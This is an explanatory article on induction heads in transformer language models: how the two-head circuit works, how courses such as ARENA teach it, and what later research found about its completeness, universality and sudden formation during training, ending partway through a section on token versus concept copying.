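# Induction heads as the first circuit in learning mechanistic interpretability

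## What is an induction head, and how does it work?

An induction head is a small component of a language model that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Dursley" and, some sentences later, "Mrs" appears again. An induction head finds the word that followed "Mrs" the first time and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The same rule applies to any pair of words, including pairs that did not appear in the model's training data. Induction heads are among the best-understood parts of language models, and newcomers commonly study them first when learning mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal workings.

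The idea comes from two papers by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analyzed very small models and found the mechanism in those with two layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for it in 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, which is a model's use of earlier text in the same input to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. They measured in-context learning by loss, the size of the model's prediction error. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning, which here means inferring that B will probably follow A again if it did so earlier in the text.

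### Tokens, heads and the residual stream

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. At each position, the model outputs a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token.

Most current language models are transformers, which begin by converting each token into a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers often use for experiments, this vector has 768 numbers. Nanda, in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, compares the residual stream to a shared memory, because layers can pass information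 to one another only through it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits.

A standard transformer alternates attention layers with MLP (feed-forward) layers. An MLP layer processes each position separately, so only attention layers can move information between positions. In these models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream. At the current position, a head forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector at each position up to and including the current one. Positions that match better receive a larger share of attention. The head then takes a weighted average of what the attended positions hold and adds it to the current position. Separate sets of weights determine where the head attends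 and what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit (for query and key) and the OV circuit (for output and value).

In this field, "circuit" also refers more broadly to a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Nanda concedes that the term is fuzzy. Researchers commonly check whether a proposed circuit matters in two ways. Ablation removes or replaces a component's output to see whether a behaviour depends on it. Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to test its causal effect.

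### Working through K P Q R K

In the sequence K P Q R K, each letter stands for one token. K first occurs at position 1, followed by P. If the pattern repeats, the token at position 6 will be P. Two heads in different layers produce this prediction.

The previous-token head, in the earlier layer, attends from each position to the previous one and copies that token's identity forward. At position 2, the residual stream already records that the token is P, and the head adds a mark meaning "preceded by K". Position 3 receives "preceded by P", position 4 "preceded by Q" and position 5 "preceded by R". The mark does not erase the token's identity, because a head can write into directions of the residual stream that the token's embedding hardly uses.

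The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, its query represents the current token, K, and its key at each earlier position represents the preceding token, which the previous-token head wrote there. The query for K matches the key at position 2, so the head attends to position 2. Its OV circuit copies the token there, P, which raises P's logit.

The head attends to the token after the earlier K, not to the earlier K itself. Elhage and colleagues describe this shift of the keys by one token as the central trick of the mechanism. The identity of P has almost no influence on whether the head attends to position 2, but it determines what the head copies from there.

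Softmax turns the match scores into shares of attention. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these powers. If position 2 scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, position 2 gets a share of $e^5/(e^5+4)$, or 148.4 divided by 152.4, which is about 0.97.

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Match score from position 5 | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
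| 1 | K | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | P | preceded by K | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | Q | preceded by P | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | R | preceded by Q | 0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | K | preceded by R | 0 | 0.007 |

A longer text requires a higher score. Against 999 zeros instead of four, a score of 5 would get only about 13% of the attention, and getting back to 97% would take a score of about 10.5. An induction head that works over long passages therefore needs a strong and selective match.

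Once P is in place at position 6, the same two heads can predict the next token. The query now represents P, the matching mark "preceded by P" is at position 3, and the induction head copies Q. In this way, an induction head can reproduce a whole repeated sentence, one token at a time. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text, which contributes almost nothing.

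### The same steps in matrices

The models in the 2021 paper were attention-only. The team left out MLP layers because it had made much less progress in understanding them. This was a drastic simplification, since MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but it made the weights much easier to interpret. With the attention pattern held fixed, the rest of such a model is linear (apart from a normalisation step), so one can multiply the weight matrices together and read the product as a table whose rows and columns are both tokens.

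Elhage and colleagues treat vectors as columns. A head has four weight matrices, which combine into two:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K \qquad\qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. The score that position $i$ gives to an earlier position $j$ is $x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j$. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A_{ij}$, and the head adds $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the stream at position $i$. (TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing the internal activations of language models, treats vectors as rows, so the products appear there in the opposite order.)

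In the first layer the residual stream holds little except the token embeddings, which the matrix $W_E$ supplies. The score between two tokens is then an entry of $W_E^T W_{QK} W_E$, a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. By the second layer, the stream at position $j$ also contains what the previous-token head wrote there, namely $W_{OV}^{prev} W_E$ applied to the token at position $j-1$. When the induction head forms its keys from this material, its score gains the term

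$$M = W_E^T\, W_{QK}^{ind}\, W_{OV}^{prev}\, W_E$$

Read from right to left, the product embeds the preceding token, passes it through the previous-token head's OV circuit, and uses the induction head's QK circuit to compare the result with the current token's embedding. This is K-composition, in which a later head forms its keys from an earlier head's output. The entry of $M$ in row *a* and column *b* is the score when the current token is *a* and the candidate position is preceded by *b*. Induction requires a high score when *a* and *b* are the same token, so $M$ should be largest on its diagonal. In the worked example, the entry for K with itself is 5, and the entries for K with P, Q and R are 0.

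A separate matrix, $W_U W_{OV}^{ind} W_E$, describes copying, where $W_U$ is the unembedding. It shows how attending to each token changes the logit of every token. For an induction head, this matrix should also have a strong positive diagonal, so that attending to P raises P's logit.

With 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect. Elhage and colleagues summarised each table by its eigenvalues, whose sum equals the sum of the diagonal. Positive eigenvalues indicate, roughly, that the table maps tokens back to themselves. When the team plotted the heads of a two-layer model by how positive the eigenvalues of the two tables were, all the induction heads fell in the corner where both were strongly positive. This tested the theory because the team had identified the induction heads by their strong composition with an earlier head, which does not by itself imply a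 positive match. The measure is imperfect, since a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it ought to copy.

The team also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help with such a sequence, but the heads still attended where the theory predicted.

Induction can involve more than two heads. A software bug had hidden some of the composition in the model, and a later corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. This allows them to match a prefix longer than one token. Models that store each token's position in the residual stream can produce the same behaviour another way. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and the induction head then attends one place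 further on. For K P Q R K, the earlier head would retrieve "position 1" and the induction head would attend to position 2. This is called Q-composition because it alters the induction head's query instead of its key. Olsson and colleagues report evidence of it in GPT-2.

The matching tokens don't have to be identical either. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, examined attention heads in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial Anthropic model, by splitting their inputs and outputs into interpretable features. They expect a head that copies literally to mainly match "current token is X" in the query with "token after X" in the key, as in the worked example. One head they found matches rhymes instead. At "gleam" it attends to the line break after an earlier "dream", because the query carries a feature for the vowel sound and the key carries a feature for a line break after that sound.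 The inexact matching happens entirely in the QK circuit, and the head then copies the line break as a literal induction head would.

### Why one layer is not enough

In an ordinary one-layer model, a head computes its score from only the two tokens it compares and their positions, because no earlier head has added information about either token's neighbours. At position 5 of K P Q R K, the score for P can depend on P's identity and position, but not on the fact that K came before it.

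The sequence K P Q R K should continue with P, because P followed the earlier K. Swapping the first K with Q gives Q P K R K, which should continue with R. P, R and the final K occupy the same positions in both sequences, so a head in a one-layer model gives P the same attention score in both, and the same is true of R. The ratio of its attention to the two tokens therefore cannot change, even though the correct continuation does.

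One-layer models use a cruder method than induction heads. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer attention-only model amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a set of "skip-trigrams", rules in which an earlier token and the current token together make some next token more likely. Many of these rules copy the earlier token, but only to places where that token is generally plausible. The format also causes errors. If a single head makes "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

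*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proved that a one-layer transformer can perform the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something together. As *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) summarises the bound, the number of heads, multiplied by their dimension and numerical precision, must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. A standard one-layer transformer therefore cannot perform the task at any reasonable size. This limit does not apply to every design. When Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key could blend with the key one position back, a single layer was sufficient.

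### Two definitions under one name

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) defines induction heads by their mechanism. An induction head copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it locates that token through composition with a head in an earlier layer. To confirm that a head meets this definition, a researcher has to trace the composition in the weights.

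Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour because they wanted to study large models with MLP layers, whose weights are much harder to analyse, and needed a criterion that they could apply to every model in the same way. Under their definition, an induction head is any head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). On ordinary text, a simple copying head of the one-layer kind may attend to the right token merely because that token would be plausible next. Testing on random tokens excludes such heads because no token is a more plausible continuation than any other.

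For the prefix-matching score, the team generated 25 random tokens, repeated them four times, and averaged each head's attention to the positions an induction head should attend to. The paper describes this score confusingly in places, and in some later descriptions the head attends to the earlier copy itself. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) correctly describes it as attention to the tokens that directly followed the earlier copies. That study found that about 3% of heads in Meta's Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. Heads thus fall along a continuum, and any cut-off between induction heads and the rest is a convention.

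The two definitions largely agree in small attention-only models, where Olsson and colleagues found that behavioural scores correlated well with measures taken from the weights. In other models, this agreement is an assumption. In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Variengien reports meeting many people who wrongly believed that researchers had worked out the mechanism of induction heads in large models. A head that uses the two-head mechanism will pass the behavioural test, but a head can also pass it by other means. It could even do something quite different on natural text and fall back on induction only when given random tokens, which contain no other patterns it can use.

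Chan's *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI alignment discussions* points out that behaviour is far easier to verify, while a correct account of the mechanism allows many more predictions, such as what will happen when a researcher ablates the head. Researchers go wrong when they establish only the behaviour but make predictions that depend on the mechanism. For example, a high prefix-matching score for a head deep inside a large model shows where that head attends on repeated random tokens, but not that it relies on a previous-token head.

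## Why do courses start with induction heads, and what do learners do?

Induction heads have been used in teaching since they first appeared in the literature. To accompany the 2021 framework, Anthropic researchers posted pencil-and-paper exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread, their website for interpretability work. Learners write down individual weights of attention heads so that the heads carry out a given algorithm. The researchers had found that this helped them check their own understanding down to single parameters. As a warm-up, learners combine two previous-token heads from successive layers to look two tokens back, in a model whose residual stream has only 16 numbers. They then build an induction head in two ways.

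The first way is to retrieve a position and move one place forward (the Q-composition variant). It suits models that store position $n$ as pairs of numbers $(\cos \alpha n, \sin \alpha n)$, which are points on a circle. Rotating such a point by the angle $\alpha$ turns position $n$ into position $n+1$. Suppose an earlier head has found the previous copy of the current token at position $m$ and passed that position on. The induction head rotates it to form its query, whose match with the key at position $j$ is

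$$\cos\alpha(m+1)\cos\alpha j+\sin\alpha(m+1)\sin\alpha j=\cos\alpha(m+1-j)$$

This score is largest at $j=m+1$, the token after the earlier copy. A single pair repeats the same score after a full turn of the circle, so the exercises use pairs with different values of $\alpha$.

The second way is K-composition with a previous-token head. Learners need it for models with rotary attention, which encodes position without giving heads any position to copy. Both constructions prove that attention heads can implement induction, but neither involves a trained model, so they don't show whether training produces such a mechanism.

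After leaving Anthropic, Nanda wrote TransformerLens, software for studying trained models, out of frustration with the open-source tools then available. Its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* uses a search for induction heads in GPT-2 small to demonstrate how to read a model's activations. In December 2022, Nanda advised newcomers to spend at least a third of their time writing code, and sent them to a tutorial by Callum McDougall on "TransformerLens + Induction Heads". The suggested goal was to understand 80% of the solutions.

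McDougall later wrote or compiled much of the material for ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, a London bootcamp that puts its coding exercises online for free. Its chapter 1.2, "Intro to Mech Interp", teaches the same library and circuit together. ARENA held its second run in May and June 2023. The organisers still listed "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" in the first week after the optional fundamentals for the ninth run, scheduled for October and November 2026.

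### Finding the heads

Chapter 1.2 has four sections. Learners first learn to use TransformerLens on GPT-2 small, then look for induction heads by their attention patterns, then intervene on them, and finally analyse the weights.

ARENA supplies a small attention-only model for the search, in which the circuit is unusually easy to see. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Introduction to mechanistic interpretability*, a companion for study groups, the model has two layers of 12 heads each and no normalisation. Position enters its queries and keys but not its values, so a head cannot simply copy a position for a later head to use. This design removes the obvious route to the position-retrieving variant and favours K-composition. It also makes induction heads form two to three times earlier in training.

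The learner first tests the model's behaviour by drawing 50 random tokens, feeding the model two copies in a row, and plotting the loss at each position. The loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A uniform guess over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of $\ln 50{,}257$, or about 10.8 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If the random tokens are drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, no model can average a lower loss than this on the first copy, and a model trained to predict ordinary text will do worse. The demo notebook draws from only 9,000 of the tokens, which lowers the best possible average to about 9.1.

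The loss drops steeply on the second copy. A model that gives the right token a probability of 90% has a loss of only about 0.1 nats on that token. The first token of the second copy stays unpredictable, because nothing signals that the block is about to restart, but the model can look up the other 49 in the first copy.

The model cannot have memorised a new sequence, so the drop shows that it is using the prompt. The drop alone doesn't identify the component responsible, or even the algorithm. A head that always attended 49 positions back, whatever the tokens were, would produce the same curve.

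The next step is to look at attention. If positions count from 0, the token at position 50 repeats the one at position 0, and an induction head there should attend to position 1, which is 49 places back. For a block of $N$ tokens the distance is $N-1$. The learner averages each head's attention at that distance over the second copy:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=N}^{2N-1}A_{i,\,i-(N-1)}$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. This is the prefix-matching score, computed on two copies of the block instead of four. These positions form a diagonal stripe on a plot of the head's attention. In ARENA's small model, heads 1.4 and 1.10 (heads 4 and 10 of layer 1, counting from zero) usually score high, while head 0.7 attends mostly to the previous token. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, head 5.5 scores extremely high.

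A high score at one block length does not rule out the head that always attends 49 places back. Learners can rule it out by changing the length, since an induction head should attend 19 places back when the block has 20 tokens. They can also shuffle the second copy, which should weaken the stripe. arena-in-12-weeks includes both checks. It also includes a warning about labels, because head 1.4 may look like an induction head on repeated tokens but attend mainly to the first token on ordinary prose. Even a stable stripe shows only where the head attends, not what it writes or whether the prediction depends on it.

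### Intervening, and reading the weights

To test whether the model's predictions on the second copy depend on the head, the learner ablates the head by setting its output to zero, then measures the loss on that copy again. The learner does this with a TransformerLens hook, a function that runs at a named point inside the model and can change the numbers there.

The result needs a comparison because some heads matter for almost everything the model does. In the demo notebook, zeroing one head in the first layer of GPT-2 small raises the loss from 4.0 to 5.5 nats on an ordinary sentence that doesn't test induction. In arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, learners therefore measure the loss on the second copy three times: with the model intact, with the suspected induction head removed, and with a low-scoring head removed. If only removing the suspected head raises the loss much, the learner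 has causal evidence that the model relies on that head for this task.

Setting a head's output to zero may overstate or understate the head's importance. The rest of the model may never normally receive an output of all zeros, so part of the damage may come from this unusual input rather than from losing the head's function. Heads 1.4 and 1.10 both do induction, so removing one may also change little because the other still works.

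Learners also use direct logit attribution, which splits the correct token's logit into each component's contribution. In an attention-only model without normalisation, the split is exact because the logits are the sum of the contributions from the token's embedding and from each head. The method shows whether an induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to, which the attention pattern can't show. But it counts only direct contributions. A previous-token head may add almost nothing to the correct logit and still be necessary, because it affects the output through the induction head's keys. If the two-head account is right, head 0.7 should look unimportant under attribution but important under ablation.

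In the fourth section, the learner examines the weights instead of particular inputs, checking the induction head's OV circuit for copying and its QK circuit for matching. Because a head passes information through only 64 dimensions, TransformerLens can store the enormous matching table as a product of two thin matrices with about 3.2 million entries each.

Learners also calculate composition scores, as Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, describes from experience. For K-composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, Elhage and colleagues used

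$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\,W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{2}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{OV}^{1}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the later head's keys read the directions that the earlier head writes. Random matrices also score above zero, so the learner has to look for pairs that stand well above that baseline. A high score shows that the connection exists in the weights. Whether the model uses it on a given text is a matter for ablation or patching.

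A learner's companion page, *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, ranks these results from attention patterns, which it treats as clues, up to weight analysis. The ranking is a useful guide to how much each method explains, but the higher-ranked methods don't replace the lower ones. For example, weight analysis without ablation could describe a connection that has no effect in practice.

### Reasons for the choice

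Course authors justify starting with induction heads mostly by what else learners pick up. McDougall has noted that the introductory exercises also introduced learners to TransformerLens, and Nanda named learning that library as a core goal of the original tutorial. Nanda also expects small models to contain circuits that recur in far larger ones, and gives induction heads as the example.

Another of Nanda's reasons is that junior researchers often construct an elaborate explanation for a behaviour and miss a simple one. Nanda advises them to know the mechanisms found in tiny models, including induction, and to check whether some combination of them could explain the behaviour before proposing anything new.

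The exercise has other advantages that may explain why it has lasted, though this is an inference. The core circuit has two heads, while the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which identifies who received something in a sentence with two names, has 26. The test produces one number per head, and the learner knows in advance where an induction head should attend. The 2021 and 2022 papers document the answer so thoroughly that a learner who gets a strange result can usually tell that the code is wrong and not the theory.

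McDougall gives three criteria for a good exercise set, using ARENA's later sets as examples. The topic should be an active research area, and the exercises should teach both theory and coding without needing too much computing power. Induction heads clearly meet the last two criteria. Kaieda ran the chapter 1 exercises attempted so far on an Apple laptop, and ARENA also provides notebooks for Google Colab, which runs code in a browser. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* describes a learner's work on the equivalent exercise in Jacob Hilton's Deep Learning Curriculum, which took about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material.

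The first criterion fits induction heads less well. McDougall declined to write exercises on causal tracing, an influential technique, partly because it was no longer a particularly active area. Researchers still publish on induction heads, including 2026 work on rhyme-matching heads, but learners in chapter 1.2 reproduce findings from 2021 and 2022. McDougall exempts material that exists purely to lay groundwork, such as parts of the reinforcement learning chapter, and induction heads fit that exemption better than they fit the criterion.

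McDougall also wants each section to end with a satisfying result, such as a plot, not just a passed test. Induction heads suit that aim well because learners see the loss curve drop sharply halfway along, and then a bright diagonal stripe in the attention plot.

### The circuit's place in current courses

By September 2025, Nanda was telling newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics before starting small research projects. Chapter 1.2 remained on the essential list, with priority for its first three sections, which Nanda summarised as tooling, direct observation and patching. The weight-level analysis comes in the fourth. Nanda did not call that section optional, but anyone following the advice under time pressure will leave it out. Nor does weight analysis appear among the techniques that Nanda wanted every newcomer to be able to code, which were:

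- activation patching;
- linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations;
- sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features;
- searches for the texts that most strongly activate a component.

The study-group companion requires even less, only the first two sections. A learner who stops there has measured prefix matching but not copying, so has not fully applied even the behavioural definition of an induction head. The third section adds copying and causal tests, and the fourth is the only one in which learners trace the composition that Elhage and colleagues included in the definition.

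The chapter comes early in ARENA and is central to it, but later material depends on it less than its position suggests. In August 2026 Kaieda counted 12 sets of exercises in the interpretability chapter. The project's README marks all but the first two (building a transformer, then 1.2) as optional, though the website doesn't, and the README may be out of date. *Unit 2*, a list of ARENA's material by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, also puts induction heads among the main resources and IOI among the optional ones.

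When ARENA added seven sets in early 2026, on subjects such as linear probes and reasoning models, it recommended the transformer-building set as a prerequisite for all of them and described 1.2 only as very useful groundwork for some. ARENA used to expect learners to complete the exercises without AI coding assistance, because working through the exact matrix multiplications builds understanding. Its 2026 advice leans towards using language models to speed up the work and choosing which exercises to do in full.

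Some courses introduce induction heads later. Students in Northeastern University's Neural Mechanics course reach circuits in *Week 8* (Northeastern University, 2026), after weeks on visualising, steering and patching a model's internal representations. That week's main case is IOI, and induction comes up later in the week, chiefly in a version that copies meanings instead of exact tokens. *Induction Heads*, a chapter in an online course, also presents the circuit as a case study for students who have already learned attribution, patching and ablation.

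Some other courses still follow the older order. In *Interpretability*, Minneker (2026) lists tracing a computation through zero-, one- and two-layer transformers as the first objective of a lecture. The Bau Lab's website hosts the Neural Mechanics course, but the lab also has another course site where induction heads come straight after the chapter on transformers.

Neural Mechanics students especially need to learn methods first, because each has to map how a model computes a concept for their own project. They practise in the circuits class by using an automated method to rank the heads that matter for recognising a pun, patching and ablating the top five, and discussing whether pun recognition has a compact circuit.

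## Is the circuit as simple and universal as it is taught to be?

Teaching material sometimes claims much more for induction heads than learners test in the exercises. The online chapter *Induction Heads* calls them the primary mechanism of few-shot learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. This claim developed from the 2022 Anthropic paper, which was more cautious and measured something other than few-shot learning.

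### The 2022 evidence

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss at the 50th token of a text with its loss at the 500th. Until about 2.5 billion tokens into training, the loss was less than 0.15 nats lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. By 5 billion tokens the difference was about 0.4 nats, so the model gave the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The difference then stayed constant for the rest of training. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, and the training curve had a visible bump there. The team called this a phase change. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

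Individual predictions changed as expected from induction. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model was much better after the phase change at completing "The Dursleys", which recurs. It was worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Anything else that formed in the same window would show the same correlation, so the team also intervened. It trained models with "smeared keys", the change that makes a single layer sufficient for induction. Each head learned how far to blend the key at each position with the key one position back:

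$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they had lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads. The team had no ablations for its full-scale models and graded its evidence accordingly:

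| Claim about loss-based in-context learning | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The paper also gave examples from large models. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 and also attended to the right words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another scored 0.94 and could match patterns such as a month followed by an animal. In invented lines of text with category labels, it attended from "January bird" mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird", and gave about 65% of its attention to the correct positions overall. These heads show that induction can be abstract,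 but the team chose them as interesting cases, so they don't show how much of a large model's in-context learning works this way.

### How widely induction heads appear

The 34 models in the 2022 paper are a limited test of universality, the claim that the same circuit forms in different models, because each was trained only once and most were trained on the same data in the same order. A quirk of that data could therefore have caused the phase change they share. However, small models trained only on internet books went through the same change, which counts against this explanation.

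Nanda, a co-author of the paper, later called the finding that induction heads form at the same point in training in different models "somewhat overblown", because preliminary experiments suggested that the timing depends heavily on the learning rate and on how a model encodes position. This does not weaken the claim that induction heads form.

Surveys of other models support the weaker claim. Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* maps the induction heads in about 40 open models by their prefix-matching scores. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98 on prefix matching, whereas a random head would score about 0.01. Both surveys use the behavioural definition, so they do not establish what mechanism produces the behaviour.

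Models without attention heads are a harder test. State-space models, such as Mamba, carry information forward in a running state instead of retrieving it from earlier positions. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models of several designs to recall pairs. Given A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the model should answer 3. They corrupted the first C, which made the model answer incorrectly, and then restored the original activations at one position between the first and second layers.

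In transformers, restoring the position of the 3 repaired the answer. The textbook circuit predicts this, because by then that position should hold the mark "preceded by C". In most of the Mamba models, only restoring the final C worked, which means that the first layer had already retrieved the answer by itself. Mamba can do this because each layer contains a short convolution, a filter that mixes each position with the few before it. Mamba could not learn the task when the researchers narrowed the filter to a single position, but it could with a width of two, which adds the previous token. The filter therefore supplies the same information as smeared keys.

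On a second task, in which the paired items need not be adjacent, Mamba without its convolutions learned a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's. *Towards Universality* (2024) had also described Mamba's induction mechanism as similar to the transformer's, with slight differences. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026), however, Mamba needed longer contexts than transformers before induction emerged. The architectures therefore share the algorithm of tying each token to its predecessor and looking it up later, but they carry it out with different parts.

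### How much the textbook account leaves out

*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced a way to test how complete an explanation of a circuit is. Any such explanation implies that some activations don't matter. If the explanation is right, replacing those activations with ones from an unrelated text should leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model, where the textbook account ought to do best. It measured loss only on predictions made right after tokens where induction tends to be useful. The model's loss on these was 0.160, and giving its two induction heads input from a different text raised it to 0.213. The paper then tested how much of this 0.053 gap would close if the heads received only the information they use according to a given account.

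In the textbook account, the query comes from the current token's embedding, the key from the previous-token head, and the value from the attended token's embedding. Each of these claims did better alone than all three did together:

| Account of the induction heads' inputs | Query only | Key only | Value only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
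| Also lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves the most important first-layer heads unaltered | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as always attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The query was the weakest part. First-layer heads often attend partly to the current token, which changes its representation in a regular way, and the induction heads rely on the changed version. Adding the last three tokens also helped, which is consistent with the heads responding more strongly when two tokens in a row match. The fourth account recovered the most loss but included little about what the unaltered heads do, while the fifth was more specific and recovered slightly less.

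These percentages are not true shares and can exceed 100% or fall below zero, so the 35% does not mean that about two thirds of the textbook account is wrong. The shifted key alone recovered 79%. Still, the standard account was clearly incomplete, even in a tiny model without MLP layers and on tokens chosen to favour induction. Specialists apparently knew this. When Redwood's researchers asked some of the people who wrote the 2022 paper to guess the result, their guesses were roughly right.

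The circuit's output is also less rigid than the account suggests. Suppose K has occurred three times, followed twice by P and once by Q. A head that matches K exactly splits its attention equally among the three occurrences, so P receives two thirds and Q one third, in proportion to how often each has followed K. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can also match softly. With smaller attention weights, some attention goes to positions where the match is partial or absent, which adds evidence from shorter patterns and from the text as a whole. Statisticians call this smoothing and use it when exact matches are too rare to be reliable. The small models trained for the study used it.

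Matching is looser still in a commercial model. Luger and colleagues found induction heads in every layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Those in early layers often copied literally, while some in middle layers matched words across languages, matched antonyms, or matched "aunt" with "uncle". A survey that relies on scores based on identical tokens can overlook these looser heads.

### Why induction heads form suddenly

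*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2024) studied the phase change in two-layer attention-only models. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with arbitrary labels, then a third character of the same kind as one of them, which the model had to label. The labels changed between sequences, so the model could not memorise them. For a while it chose between the two labels at random, then its accuracy rose abruptly from 50% to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

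To find the cause, the researchers "clamped" parts of the circuit, which means that they supplied the correct result of one computation from the start of training and watched the model learn the rest. They identified three parts that have to develop together:

- the previous-token head;
- the match between the induction head's queries and keys;
- the copying of the attended label to the output.

When they clamped everything except copying, the model learned copying smoothly, without a sudden jump.

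A simplified version of their toy model shows why the combination behaves differently. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be $\frac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a model's weights during training, then increases $a$ at the rate

$$bc\,(1-abc)$$

If all three strengths are 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1 and the third is still 0.1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times as high. Improving one part hardly helps while the other two are weak, so the loss stays flat for a long time. Once all three have grown a little, each speeds up the others and the loss drops suddenly.

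This also helps explain why the timing varies. The model took longer to learn matching when there were more kinds of character, and longer to learn copying when there were more labels. Either delay postponed the whole phase change.

In the trained model, several of the eight second-layer heads did induction. They took input from three previous-token heads, with no one-to-one pairing. The strongest induction head could reach 98% accuracy alone, but the others together did about as well without it. Ablating any single head therefore had almost no effect. A model with only one active second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly. The models were small and the task artificial, so larger language models may distribute induction across their heads differently.

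### Copying tokens and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that largely separate groups of heads copy exact tokens and meanings in four open models, whereas the translation head in the 2022 paper had suggested that the same heads do both. When a model is about to copy "windowpane", which takes several tokens, token induction heads attend to the word's first token, while concept induction heads attend to its last, where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

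The team found the concept heads by activation patching. They copied each head's output from a prompt with a repeated word into a corrupted prompt without the repetition, and checked whether this made the word's second token more likely. A head that copies one token at a time should affect only the first token.

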